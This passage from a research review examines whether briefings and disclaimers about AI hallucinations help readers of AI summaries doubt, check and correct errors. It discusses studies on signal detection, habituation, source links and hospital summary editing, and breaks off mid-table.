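Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers in the table are illustrative and start from the earlier example of Marta without a briefing. She accepted 60% of false statements and 90% of accurate ones, so she flagged 40% and 10%.

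| | False statements flagged | Accurate statements flagged | Difference | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Briefing makes her more suspicious | 70% | 31% | 39 points | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Briefing makes her more discerning | 55% | 5% | 50 points | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The suspicious Marta catches more errors than the discerning Marta, but she also flags nearly a third of the accurate statements. An experiment that counted only the errors caught would make suspicion look better than discernment.

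The "Difference" column, the simple measure of discernment, can mislead. It rises from 30 to 39 points when Marta becomes more suspicious, even though her sensitivity hasn't changed. The difference grows because few accurate statements were near her cut-off, so moving it affects more false statements than accurate ones. Tulin and colleagues use the signal detection measure instead of subtraction, as a more objective test of how well people sort true from false.

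The result from Nahar and colleagues is consistent with better discernment, but it doesn't rule out a modest rise in suspicion. If people were already confident about the genuine answers, slightly more suspicion could lower their ratings of the hallucinations while barely changing their ratings of the genuine answers.

Sensitivity and suspicion can also change together. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people who used a polite chatbot were more sensitive to its hallucinations, and more conservative in their responses, than people who used a neutral one. The experiment tested tone rather than warnings, but it shows why researchers need to report both measures.

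### Do warnings breed blanket doubt?

If warnings mainly make readers more likely to reject any statement, accurate or not, they could do harm, since most statements in most AI summaries are accurate. Belief in accurate content did not fall significantly in Nahar and colleagues' study or in the Korean experiment. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read about the 20% error rate did as well as the others on images where the AI was right, though most of those images were easy.

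Tulin and colleagues did find blanket doubt. They showed some of their 897 Canadian participants videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art, then asked all of them to judge online news items. The videos made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling false items from genuine ones. But the videos covered what these tools can produce, including deliberate fakes, without explaining how to spot it. Marta's briefing would cover one tool's accidental errors, which gives her less reason to doubt the news in general.

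Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried to make some participants distrust an AI's advice. In their experiments, 131 people sorted images, either two types of geometric shapes or real and AI-generated pictures. They worked alone in one session and with advice from a pretend AI in another. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. One group read that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the other errors, and that they should stay cautious. The other group read that the AI was very good but might make some errors, and that they should make use of it.

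The researchers measured how much the advice changed people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (*d′*). Correct advice raised *d′* by about 1.4 in the group told to be cautious and 1.5 in the other, a small but reliable difference. Incorrect advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, which are too close to show a reliable difference. So the instruction to be cautious slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and gave people hardly any protection from bad advice.

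This is a fair point against telling people to be wary, but it falls well short of showing that warnings make people doubt everything the AI says. Both groups had read that the AI made errors, so the study compared a firm warning with a mild one. The groups did not clearly differ in how much they said they trusted or distrusted the AI, which suggests that the firm warning created little distrust. The group given the firm warning accepted 85% of the correct advice and 44% of the incorrect advice, compared with 86% and 46% in the other group.

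Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a clearer trade-off. They had 400 people answer logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. They tested three ways of making people more careful, which generally reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. The exception was a written disclaimer, which helped people choose better between the advice and their own judgement, but only on the logic questions. Perhaps this is because people can check an argument by thinking it through, but can't count jellybeans they can't see. If so, a warning should be most useful where readers have a way to check, such as a link from the summary to its source.

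The most worrying result on accurate content comes from *Visible sources and invisible risks*, in which Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight social media posts about food safety and disease prevention. ChatGPT had written all the posts, and half were correct and half false. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red label reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and raised the credibility of false ones.

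The label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that it makes people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less credible. The label may instead have just made participants less sure of themselves. The researchers had picked correct posts that people found credible and false posts that people mostly didn't, so less confident participants would have rated both closer to the middle of the scale.

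But a label like this only tells readers that AI wrote the text, which Marta already knows about her summaries. It doesn't warn her about errors, so she has to guess what the authorship means for accuracy. All the participants had also read at the start that some of the posts were incorrect, so in a sense they had all been warned, and the label added only the authorship. The experiment is good evidence against relying on "AI-generated" labels to fight misinformation, but it provides little evidence about a briefing that describes what the tool gets wrong.

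Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more trustworthy. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, people who saw the labels were less likely to believe false posts with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false posts with human-made images. If a summariser highlighted its doubtful sentences, readers might likewise become less critical of the rest.

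### From answers and articles to summaries

None of these experiments tested a warning on people reading summaries. Nahar and colleagues used answers to questions, as did Zhu and colleagues, and the Korean experiment used true and false information from an AI. Spearing and colleagues used whole articles, and Lin and Zhang used social media posts. Vicente and Matute used image classification, and so did Peters and Scharlau. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, only one included summarising articles, and its researchers tested the effect of having a search page open on the screen, with no warning.

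In one way, warnings should work better on summaries. If Marta doubts the summary, she can open the council's notice and find the right answer, whereas Spearing and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the invented professor against.

In other ways, errors in summaries are harder to spot. People need little warning to question a neon green sun, but "eight weeks" is a plausible time for a pool to close. A warning about false statements also gives Marta no reason to look for what the summary has left out, such as the missing step-free changing room.

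Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They find it more promising to tell people where an AI tends to fail, though the evidence for this is limited. For summaries, that would mean telling Marta to compare the dates and numbers with the notice, be wary of phrases like "most local families", and check the notice for anything important the summary leaves out.

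## The case that briefing changes little

A third view is that another warning changes neither what people believe nor what they do, because most users already know that AI makes mistakes and many stopped noticing the disclaimer under the chat box long ago. The tolerance view and the critical view both assume that a warning tells people something they didn't know or had forgotten, but on this view it seldom does.

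Warned users would behave like unwarned ones if they already knew about errors or if they ignored the warning. Marta, who runs the swimming group, may be checking the dates without prompting in the first case and checking nothing in the second.

### What people already know

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does, and only 2% said it never does. AI users and non-users gave broadly similar answers. Warning the average American that AI can make mistakes therefore adds little to what they already believe.

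The researchers also asked an open question about whether people checked AI output, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least some of the time, and 24% said they rarely or never did. But they had first been asked how often AI makes mistakes and which kinds, which may have encouraged them to present themselves as careful. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. Most answers were short, so others may have done this without saying so, but "I check" can also mean rereading the text.

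Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that this doesn't catch errors that look fine. Marta, for example, would question a pool closure of eight years but not one of eight weeks.

Some respondents had stopped checking AI's answers. One used to check but had come to trust the answers after using AI for a long time. Another wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". Both presumably knew that AI can be wrong, so a reminder would not have removed their reasons for skipping the checks.

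There is similar evidence on search summaries. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 65% of US adults came across these summaries at least sometimes. About half of those who had seen them had at least some trust in them, and Kelley and colleagues cite Pew's figure of 46% who did not. Distrust is therefore common even though most adults see the summaries, but these figures don't show how many of the doubters open the linked pages and how many read only the summary.

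### The warnings people like

Kelley and colleagues also showed people sample statements like those AI companies use. Respondents had two virtual highlighters, one for words they liked or found helpful and one for those they disliked or found unhelpful. One statement included the warning "AI can make mistakes" and the instruction "Verify the results". About 1.5 people marked the warning as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful. For the instruction, the ratio was 4 to 1.

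The researchers conclude that companies should give clear advice on checking instead of vague, repeated warnings. This is sensible, but the exercise measured how much respondents liked the warnings, and a warning people dislike can still work. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which are reassuring but don't help anyone find an error. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has its own reasons to prefer friendly notices.

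Perhaps more usefully, some people said they wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which topics it handles more reliably, and how to check an answer quickly. They knew that errors happen but not where to look for them. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap, with people overestimating the meeting assistant even after reading how accurate it was.

### Three experiments with disclaimers

The experiments most often cited for this view come from *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025). Participants read a short text about AI, then a science article they believed AI had written, alone or with human help. Some of the introductory texts only described the technology, while others added its strengths, its limitations or both. Participants then rated the credibility of the article and its author.

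| Participants | Subject of the article | Effect of the disclaimer on the article's credibility | Effect on the author's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 German speakers, November 2021 | Climate change | None | Small and inconsistent |
| 409 Americans, July 2022 | Fat-shaming | No clear effect | Lower after reading about AI's limitations, but only when AI was the sole author |
| 512 German speakers, August 2024 | Social media and mental health | None | Slightly higher after reading about either strengths or limitations |

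The first experiment also varied the tone of the article. On a seven-point scale, people rated a neutral version almost one point more credible than one with words like "catastrophic" and "terrifying". Reading about AI's limitations instead of its strengths made no significant difference. The third experiment included a group that saw no introductory text, and its ratings did not differ from those of people who read the basic description.

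Few of these readers could have heard enough AI disclaimers to be tired of them. The first two experiments took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and only 31% of the people in the third had ever used a large language model.

Inattention is a better explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the results either. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 284 of 657 recruits who could not correctly say what the introductory text had emphasised. This was partly a problem with the question, since some people understandably took the basic description of AI as praise. In the third experiment, 154 of the remaining 665 people failed a test of what the disclaimer had said. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle compare the problem to people ignoring cookie notices. However, the null results come from the people who passed these tests, so they had at least taken in the disclaimer.

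The articles may explain the result. The researchers did not plant errors in them, and the one on fat-shaming listed reliable sources. Readers who have learned that AI can be wrong can still reasonably find a sound article credible. Ideally, a warning should leave belief in accurate text intact, as the successful one-off warnings did. These experiments are good evidence that disclaimers don't make people doubt everything, but they can't show whether disclaimers help people catch errors.

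The experiments suggest that disclaimers can backfire. In the third, reading about AI's limitations made the author seem more credible. The researchers suggest that even unflattering information about a technology may count in its favour, especially among people who know little about it. In *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025), the dissertation that includes these experiments, Henestrosa concludes more broadly that readers may not care much whether AI wrote a text.

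### When people are doubtful already

Prior doubt better explains the result of a trial with medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three case descriptions, each written to fit two diagnoses. For each case, the students chose one diagnosis, read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. Half of them saw ChatGPT's standard warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

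Students who were warned changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who were not. Both groups gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its margin of error allows for the warning roughly halving the odds that students changed their diagnosis, or more than doubling them. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so changing wasn't a mistake, and the trial measured deference to ChatGPT rather than acceptance of errors. The warning may also have affected the students who kept their original diagnosis. In the warned group, 60% of these students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% in the other group, although the difference fell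 just short of significance.

### One model behind two interfaces

Outside the laboratory, people see warnings alongside a tool's branding, and their habits and the tool's reputation may also matter. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that ran its own chatbot. Of these, 116 regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT. Both tools ran on GPT-4o, though users of the university's chatbot could switch to another model. ChatGPT showed its usual warning under the text box. The university's chatbot had the university's name and colours, and its only mention of hallucinations was on the login page.

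These users rated their own caution at 4.13 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 4.18 with the university's chatbot, a difference that was not significant. If standing warnings made people more careful, the ChatGPT rating should have been higher. Caution also didn't differ clearly between people who used only ChatGPT and people who used only the university's chatbot, so the result probably isn't due to users applying ChatGPT's warning to both tools.

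But the three questions about caution did not combine well into a single score. They asked whether people checked important information elsewhere, considered how much accuracy mattered before using the tool, and adjusted their prompts to get more reliable answers. Someone might do one of these and not the others, so the average of the three answers is a rough measure of caution. Scores were also above 4 for both tools, which left little room for a warning to raise them.

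The same users reported noticing more hallucinations in ChatGPT (3.85 out of 5) than in the university's chatbot (3.23), and they trusted ChatGPT less. The university's chatbot showed no sign of being more accurate. When Hannig and colleagues put 50 trick questions to each tool, the university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

This finding counts against the view that warnings change little. The researchers suggest that the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat may have made people less alert. If so, ChatGPT's disclaimer helped keep people alert, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the branding. People also used ChatGPT more for private purposes, where they may have come across different errors. Settling the matter would take an experiment in which everyone uses the same chatbot with the same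 branding, and half of them see the warning.

### Getting used to a warning

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. A disclaimer seems likely to produce it, because the wording is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If about one claim in nine lacks support, as in Xu and colleagues' study of Google's overviews, a reader who checks a single claim after each warning will usually find nothing wrong. After a few weeks of this, ignoring the warning is fairly reasonable.

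Direct evidence that this happens with AI disclaimers is scarce. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking notices in familiar places, from an exploratory survey in which 52 people rated short pieces of advice. Moving the disclaimer or setting it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the ratings can't have measured its influence well. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the AI. That fits the result of Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment, but it is one person's remark.

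Making people click on a warning may not make it effective. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the experiment on AI-written political opinions, the two pop-ups that writers had to acknowledge had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. The pop-ups warned about changes to how the writer came across, not about factual errors, and people may mind a false date more than an overly confident tone. Still, the writers had to click on the warnings, so failure to notice them is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

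None of these studies followed people through months of seeing the same disclaimer, so the idea that its effect fades with repetition is still a plausible guess based on how people treat other notices. A study could test it by comparing how much new users check summaries in their first and tenth weeks, with and without the disclaimer.

### Where a warning can fail

Blanchard and colleagues give the most careful account of why warnings might achieve so little. Their review appeared in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, according to Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where one of them works. It covers "organization-backed" AI advisors, tools that people believe provide information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant.

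Besides separating doubt, checking and reliance, the reviewers distinguish between trying to check an answer and succeeding. Suppose the council put the faulty pool summary on its own website:

- Marta may doubt the eight weeks, or it may not occur to her to do so.
- If she doubts it, she may open the original notice, or decide that the council must know its own dates.
- If she opens the notice, she may find the six weeks, or see that 3 March is correct and stop there.
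- If she finds the error, she may correct it, or send the summary anyway because thirty parents are waiting.

A warning mainly affects whether people doubt the summary. It could double the number who do and still barely change what the parents receive, if most of the doubters never open the notice. A study that recorded only the final message would find that the warning had no effect.

Most of the available studies measure what people finally accepted or decided. Of the 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues count only six that examined verification and two that examined skepticism. So when they describe the effects of general warnings as the "weakest and most mixed", they mostly mean effects on those final outcomes.

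That verdict rests on little evidence, since only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. Kıyak and colleagues tested students who were already sceptical, Spearing and colleagues put the disclaimer after the article, and Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer did help people with logic questions. The review also leaves out a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues in which a one-sentence warning worked. "Weak and mixed" fairly describes this small group of studies, but they don't establish that general warnings fail.

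A public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by mid-May 2026, long after newspapers had made lawyers' fake citations notorious. Blanchard and colleagues see this as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. But the database doesn't include filings from lawyers who read about those cases and began to check their citations, so it can't show how many did.

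The organisation that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the tool as well. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the doubt that the disclaimer is meant to raise. Marta would then get both messages from the council, and the reassuring one would probably be more prominent.

### Who still has something to learn

A standing disclaimer is also the weakest form of briefing. Its failure is therefore poor evidence against telling people which parts of a summary to check against the source, and even weaker evidence against courses.

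The argument that people already know AI makes mistakes is also strongest for regular users, and new people keep starting to use it. Kelley and colleagues accept that beginners may need more reminders. They cite Ipsos polling in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026. Many people therefore started using AI after the May 2025 survey. Most had probably heard about its mistakes, but few can have had much practice spotting them.

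## Do briefed users correct the errors?

A new user can learn something useful from a briefing, but the parents in Marta's swimming group benefit only if she corrects "eight weeks" to "six weeks" before forwarding the summary. The briefing may make her more willing to do that, more suspicious of the summary, or both, but she may still forward it uncorrected.

No experiment has directly tested whether briefed users correct errors in AI summaries. The closest evidence comes from doctors editing AI drafts, people who could check a summary only against their memory, and tools that help readers compare a summary with its source.

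### Losses at every step

A user can drop out at any step between doubting a summary and correcting it, so the shares who get through each one multiply:

*share corrected = share who suspect × share of those who compare × share of those who find it × share of those who repair it*

The table uses invented numbers for 100 users who each receive a summary with one error.

| | Suspect | Compare | Find | Repair | Errors corrected |
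|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 10 |
| Briefing | 80% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 19 |
| Links to the source, no briefing | 40% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 23 |
| Briefing and links | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 46 |

The briefing doubles the number of suspicious users, but users still leave 81 of the 100 errors uncorrected. Even users who succeeded at each step 80% of the time would correct only 41 of the 100.

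This is also why people's willingness to correct errors is a poor guide to how many they correct. Someone who tells a researcher that she would fix any mistake she found is describing the last step. In the top row, 80% of the people who find the error repair it, yet only 10 of the 100 errors get fixed. The Americans who told Kelley and colleagues that they checked AI output were describing a middle step, and their answers don't show whether they found any errors.

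The second row probably overstates the benefit of briefings. People who become suspicious only because of a warning may be less determined to check than people who were already suspicious. If a quarter of them compared the summary with its source, instead of half, the briefing would raise the total from 10 to 14.

Suspicion also doesn't always affect what people do. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews, and most said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them as stronger, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. The researchers doubt that more scepticism would help, because these people were already sceptical and didn't realise that the summary had shaped their judgement. These results don't measure overreliance,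 since an accurate summary can be a good influence.

A user who routinely compares every summary with its source doesn't need to suspect an error before checking. The software engineers in Weisz and colleagues' study planned to handle translated code this way.

### Hospital residents with three minutes

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI tool at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarises a patient's stay from the medical record. The researchers picked 100 admissions from December 2023, each with a summary by the patient's own physicians and a draft from the tool. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries, with 10 minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

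The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' versions. Eight attending physicians, who are senior to residents, then compared the edited versions without knowing which was which. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 verdicts. The attendings found fewer invented or mistaken entries in the physicians' version in 52 verdicts and in the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129.

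Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes the attendings as flagging more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. That is fair shorthand, but they compared each AI draft with the physicians' version and didn't count errors. Of the 52 ratings that favored the physicians' version, 43 rated it only slightly better. Two attendings judging the same pair gave exactly the same rating less than half the time.

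The residents didn't know which drafts came from an AI, though some may have guessed from the style. So nobody had briefed them on the tool's errors, and the errors they left in aren't clear evidence that they trusted the AI. They had been trained on a quality standard that required summaries to be complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning free of hallucinations and other wrong entries. They knew that removing errors was part of the job, whoever had made them.

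Residents may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts needed less work. They added an average of 197 characters to an AI draft and 359 to a physician's, and the attendings rated the edited AI versions as more complete. Residents deleted similar amounts of text from both (396 and 422 characters), and deletion is the usual way to remove an invented detail. The AI drafts were longer, though, so a smaller share of their text was deleted.

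The attendings saw only the edited versions, so the pilot can't show how many errors the drafts started with or how many the residents caught. But it suggests that people with medical training, access to the record and instructions to remove mistakes still leave some errors in, at least when they have three minutes to edit. Small and colleagues admit that the time limits may have been too tight and let more errors through.

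The models were also early ones. At a Dutch hospital in April 2025, clinicians rated 292 AI summaries about as correct as the physicians' versions, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that errors were rare in a small live pilot. Better drafts leave doctors less to correct, but neither result shows whether a warning helps them correct the errors that remain.

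Small and colleagues write that researchers still need to test whether disclaimers about hallucinations improve medical records. William Small, who led the pilot, told Becker's that users need to know what types of errors AI makes and how convincing it can be. NYU Langone has linked every fact in the AI summaries to the original clinical note. It also plans a randomised trial comparing clinicians with and without the tool, but the trial won't test a briefing about it.

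### When the only source is memory

People who read a summary of a meeting they attended often check it only against their own memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a misleading summary affects that memory. They showed people a short animated video of a car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a summary that was either accurate or named the wrong sign, then answered questions about the video.

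Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. The question offered two answers, so guessing would have produced about 50%. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), which puts the final sample at 328 people, adds that 96.6% correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they had not forgotten the video as a whole.

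The gap between 83.6% and 44.8% probably overstates the harm, because the accurate summary reminded people of the right sign just before the test. The researchers also added the wrong sign to the AI-written summaries by hand. When they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise the videos, 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. A witness might notice a missing collision more easily than a swapped sign.

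Telling participants that an AI rather than a person had written the summary made no difference to how often they adopted the error, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. The experiment did not test a warning about errors, so it can't show whether one would have helped.

Misleading summaries sometimes distort memory less than this. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the event with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

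Looking for errors while reading may protect people from being misled. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was accurate for some participants and contained errors for others. The errors made people's memories of the incident less accurate and changed how they saw it. The researchers tested two safeguards: actively monitoring the report for errors and watching police body-camera footage. They describe both as largely effective, though in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they report only "partial protection".

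The first safeguard seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a briefing on a faulty AI report of this kind. It went further than most briefings because it gave people something to do while they read. The study measured what they remembered and thought about the incident, not whether they corrected the report. Still, it suggests that memory is of some use as a source if people check each sentence against it before a wrong detail becomes part of what they remember. A recording or notes made during the meeting would be safer.

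### Showing readers where to look

Several tools try to help readers find the errors while they read.

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture that tested highlighting in AI drafts. Business researchers at Accenture wrote executive summaries of company profiles, working from ChatGPT's drafts and any other sources they liked. One group got plain drafts. A second group got drafts with possible errors highlighted in orange and, underneath, a list in blue of details ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple highlights on text that was probably correct.

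The group with plain drafts detected 17% of the omissions. The group with errors and omissions marked detected 54%, and the group that also had purple highlights detected 48%. People with plain drafts also missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10% more in the second. The purple highlights seem to have added work without helping. People who had them took 43% longer on the first task and 61% longer on the second than people with plain drafts, while marking only errors and omissions made no significant difference to time.

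These are large improvements in catching omissions. Yet people still overlooked nearly half of the missing details, even when these were listed below the draft. Their final versions were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, although the researchers had told them to use as much or as little of it as they liked.

All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. Highlighting also did not significantly change their trust in the tools or their willingness to use them. A questionnaire alone would therefore have missed a threefold difference in how many omissions people caught.

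Highlighting, like Zhu and colleagues' tailored warnings, only works if something has already located the errors. In this experiment, people and algorithms marked them together, for a tool that did not yet exist. Links from a summary to its source require less, because they only show where a claim came from, and the reader judges whether it is accurate.

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on medical notes in *Traceable Text*. The summary appeared beside the note, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. In a version for council notices, Marta could hover over "eight weeks" in the summary and see "six weeks" highlighted in the notice. The claim about the boiler might have no link at all, which would hint that the tool had made it up.

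The researchers recruited 21 people, one of whom did not finish, and asked them difficult questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations. People answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without the links (5 of 40) and 70% with them (28 of 40). They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

The 12.5% is more striking because people had the source text in both conditions. Having it was not enough when they had to find the relevant line themselves and notice that it conflicted with the summary. They were also no less confident in their answers than when they had the links. The rate should be higher in everyday reading, because the questions were deliberately tricky and people scored only if they selected every correct option.

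Links can also be wrong. Medical experts reviewed 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. The experts typically needed 10 to 25 minutes to thoroughly check a summary of about 150 words and its links against a note of about 300 words. By comparison, the NYU residents had three minutes for drafts that averaged 282 words.

### Aids that make checking worse

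A reader could also ask another AI to check for errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared this with two other aids. Their 162 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts, such as a study's location or main finding, from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

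| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

With the AI explanation, people were fastest but accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their discernment, the gap between the last two columns, was under 40 points, compared with about 65 for each of the other groups. Overall accuracy reflected little of this difference because most answers were right, and someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. Accuracy was 81% with the AI explanation and 86% with the full article, which was not a significant difference.

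The explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model asked to argue both for and against each answer might mislead people less. But a user who asks a chatbot why its summary is right is similarly asking it to justify an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Everyone in this experiment knew that an AI had produced the answers and that their job was to judge them. The researchers also excluded people who hardly opened their aid. The remaining participants had in effect completed the first two steps, suspecting and comparing, but the kind of aid still strongly affected whether they found the errors.

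Retrieved passages seem to balance speed and accuracy well, but perhaps only for simple facts. When an answer was itself a list or a short summary, people tended to do best with the full article, though its advantage over the passages was not statistically reliable. A single passage could show Marta that the pool will close for six weeks, but to check the claim that "most local families are happy to travel there", she would need to see who answered the survey and what they said. Passages chosen to match the summary are also unlikely to include the step-free changing room, which the summary omits.

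Another approach is to make people think before they use the AI's text, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tried three of these, including prompts to read first and to formulate a response. The 34 participants each completed eight tasks, in which they wrote support conversations based on a human resources document with help from an AI that sometimes hallucinated.

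They improved the quality of the writing overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some participants had the document and had already written a correct response, but then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Marta would have made the same mistake if she had told the parents that the pool would close for six weeks, then pasted in the sentence about eight.

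### What a briefing can do by itself

A briefing makes readers suspicious, but whether they then correct errors depends on whether they have the source, enough time and a practical way to compare it with the summary.

Without the source, the second share in the calculation is zero, so readers correct no errors, however suspicious they become. If the council had published only the AI summary, a warned Marta could still limit the harm from the wrong number by leaving out the length of the closure, telling the parents that it was unconfirmed or ringing the council. But she couldn't tell from the summary which details were wrong, so she might do the same with the starting date, which is correct.

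A reader who has the source but little time has to choose what to check. Telling her where summaries tend to fail, as Blanchard and colleagues would prefer, might help her use three minutes better than a bare warning would, and lessons could give her practice. But none of these experiments tested that kind of advice on summaries.

A long or technical source is hard to check even for a reader with plenty of time. Kambhamettu and colleagues' participants had the notes in front of them but, without links, missed most of what they needed. A warning might have made them search more carefully, but it would not have shown them which line to read.

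The notice about Mill Road pool is four sentences long, so Marta could read it in less than a minute. If a briefing got her to open it, she might correct the number of weeks, delete the mention of the boiler and notice that the summary leaves out the changing room. If the same summary came from a forty-page report on the council's leisure centres, the same briefing would probably leave her uneasy about the summary but no closer to correcting it.

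## Do expectations matter more than the quality of the summary?

Suppose Marta keeps using the summariser after finding mistakes in its account of the pool notice. A briefing may have prepared her for them, or the summary may have saved her enough time to be useful anyway. The difference matters to the company behind the tool. If acceptance depends mainly on expectations, a few honest sentences on the sign-up screen could keep more users than months of work on the model, but those sentences won't keep people using a poor tool if acceptance depends mainly on quality.

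The earlier experiments on expectations can't settle this, because they never varied how good the tool was overall. Both versions of Kocielnik and colleagues' meeting assistant were right half the time, and Khadpe and colleagues' chatbot was always played by a capable human.

### Four groups instead of two

A proper test would vary the briefing and the error rate independently. Some people would use a more accurate summariser and others a less accurate one, and half of each group would get a briefing first.

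Suppose everyone reads ten summaries next to their sources. The better tool makes 2 errors in total, and the worse tool makes 10. People notice 40% of the errors without a briefing and 80% with one. They score the tool out of 10, taking off half a point for each error they notice. The briefing lowers their expected score from 9 to 7.5. Satisfaction is again the score minus the expected score, and all the numbers are invented averages.

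| | Errors noticed | Score | Expected score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, no briefing | 0.8 of 2 | 9.6 | 9 | +0.6 |
| Better tool, briefing | 1.6 of 2 | 9.2 | 7.5 | +1.7 |
| Worse tool, no briefing | 4 of 10 | 8 | 9 | −1.0 |
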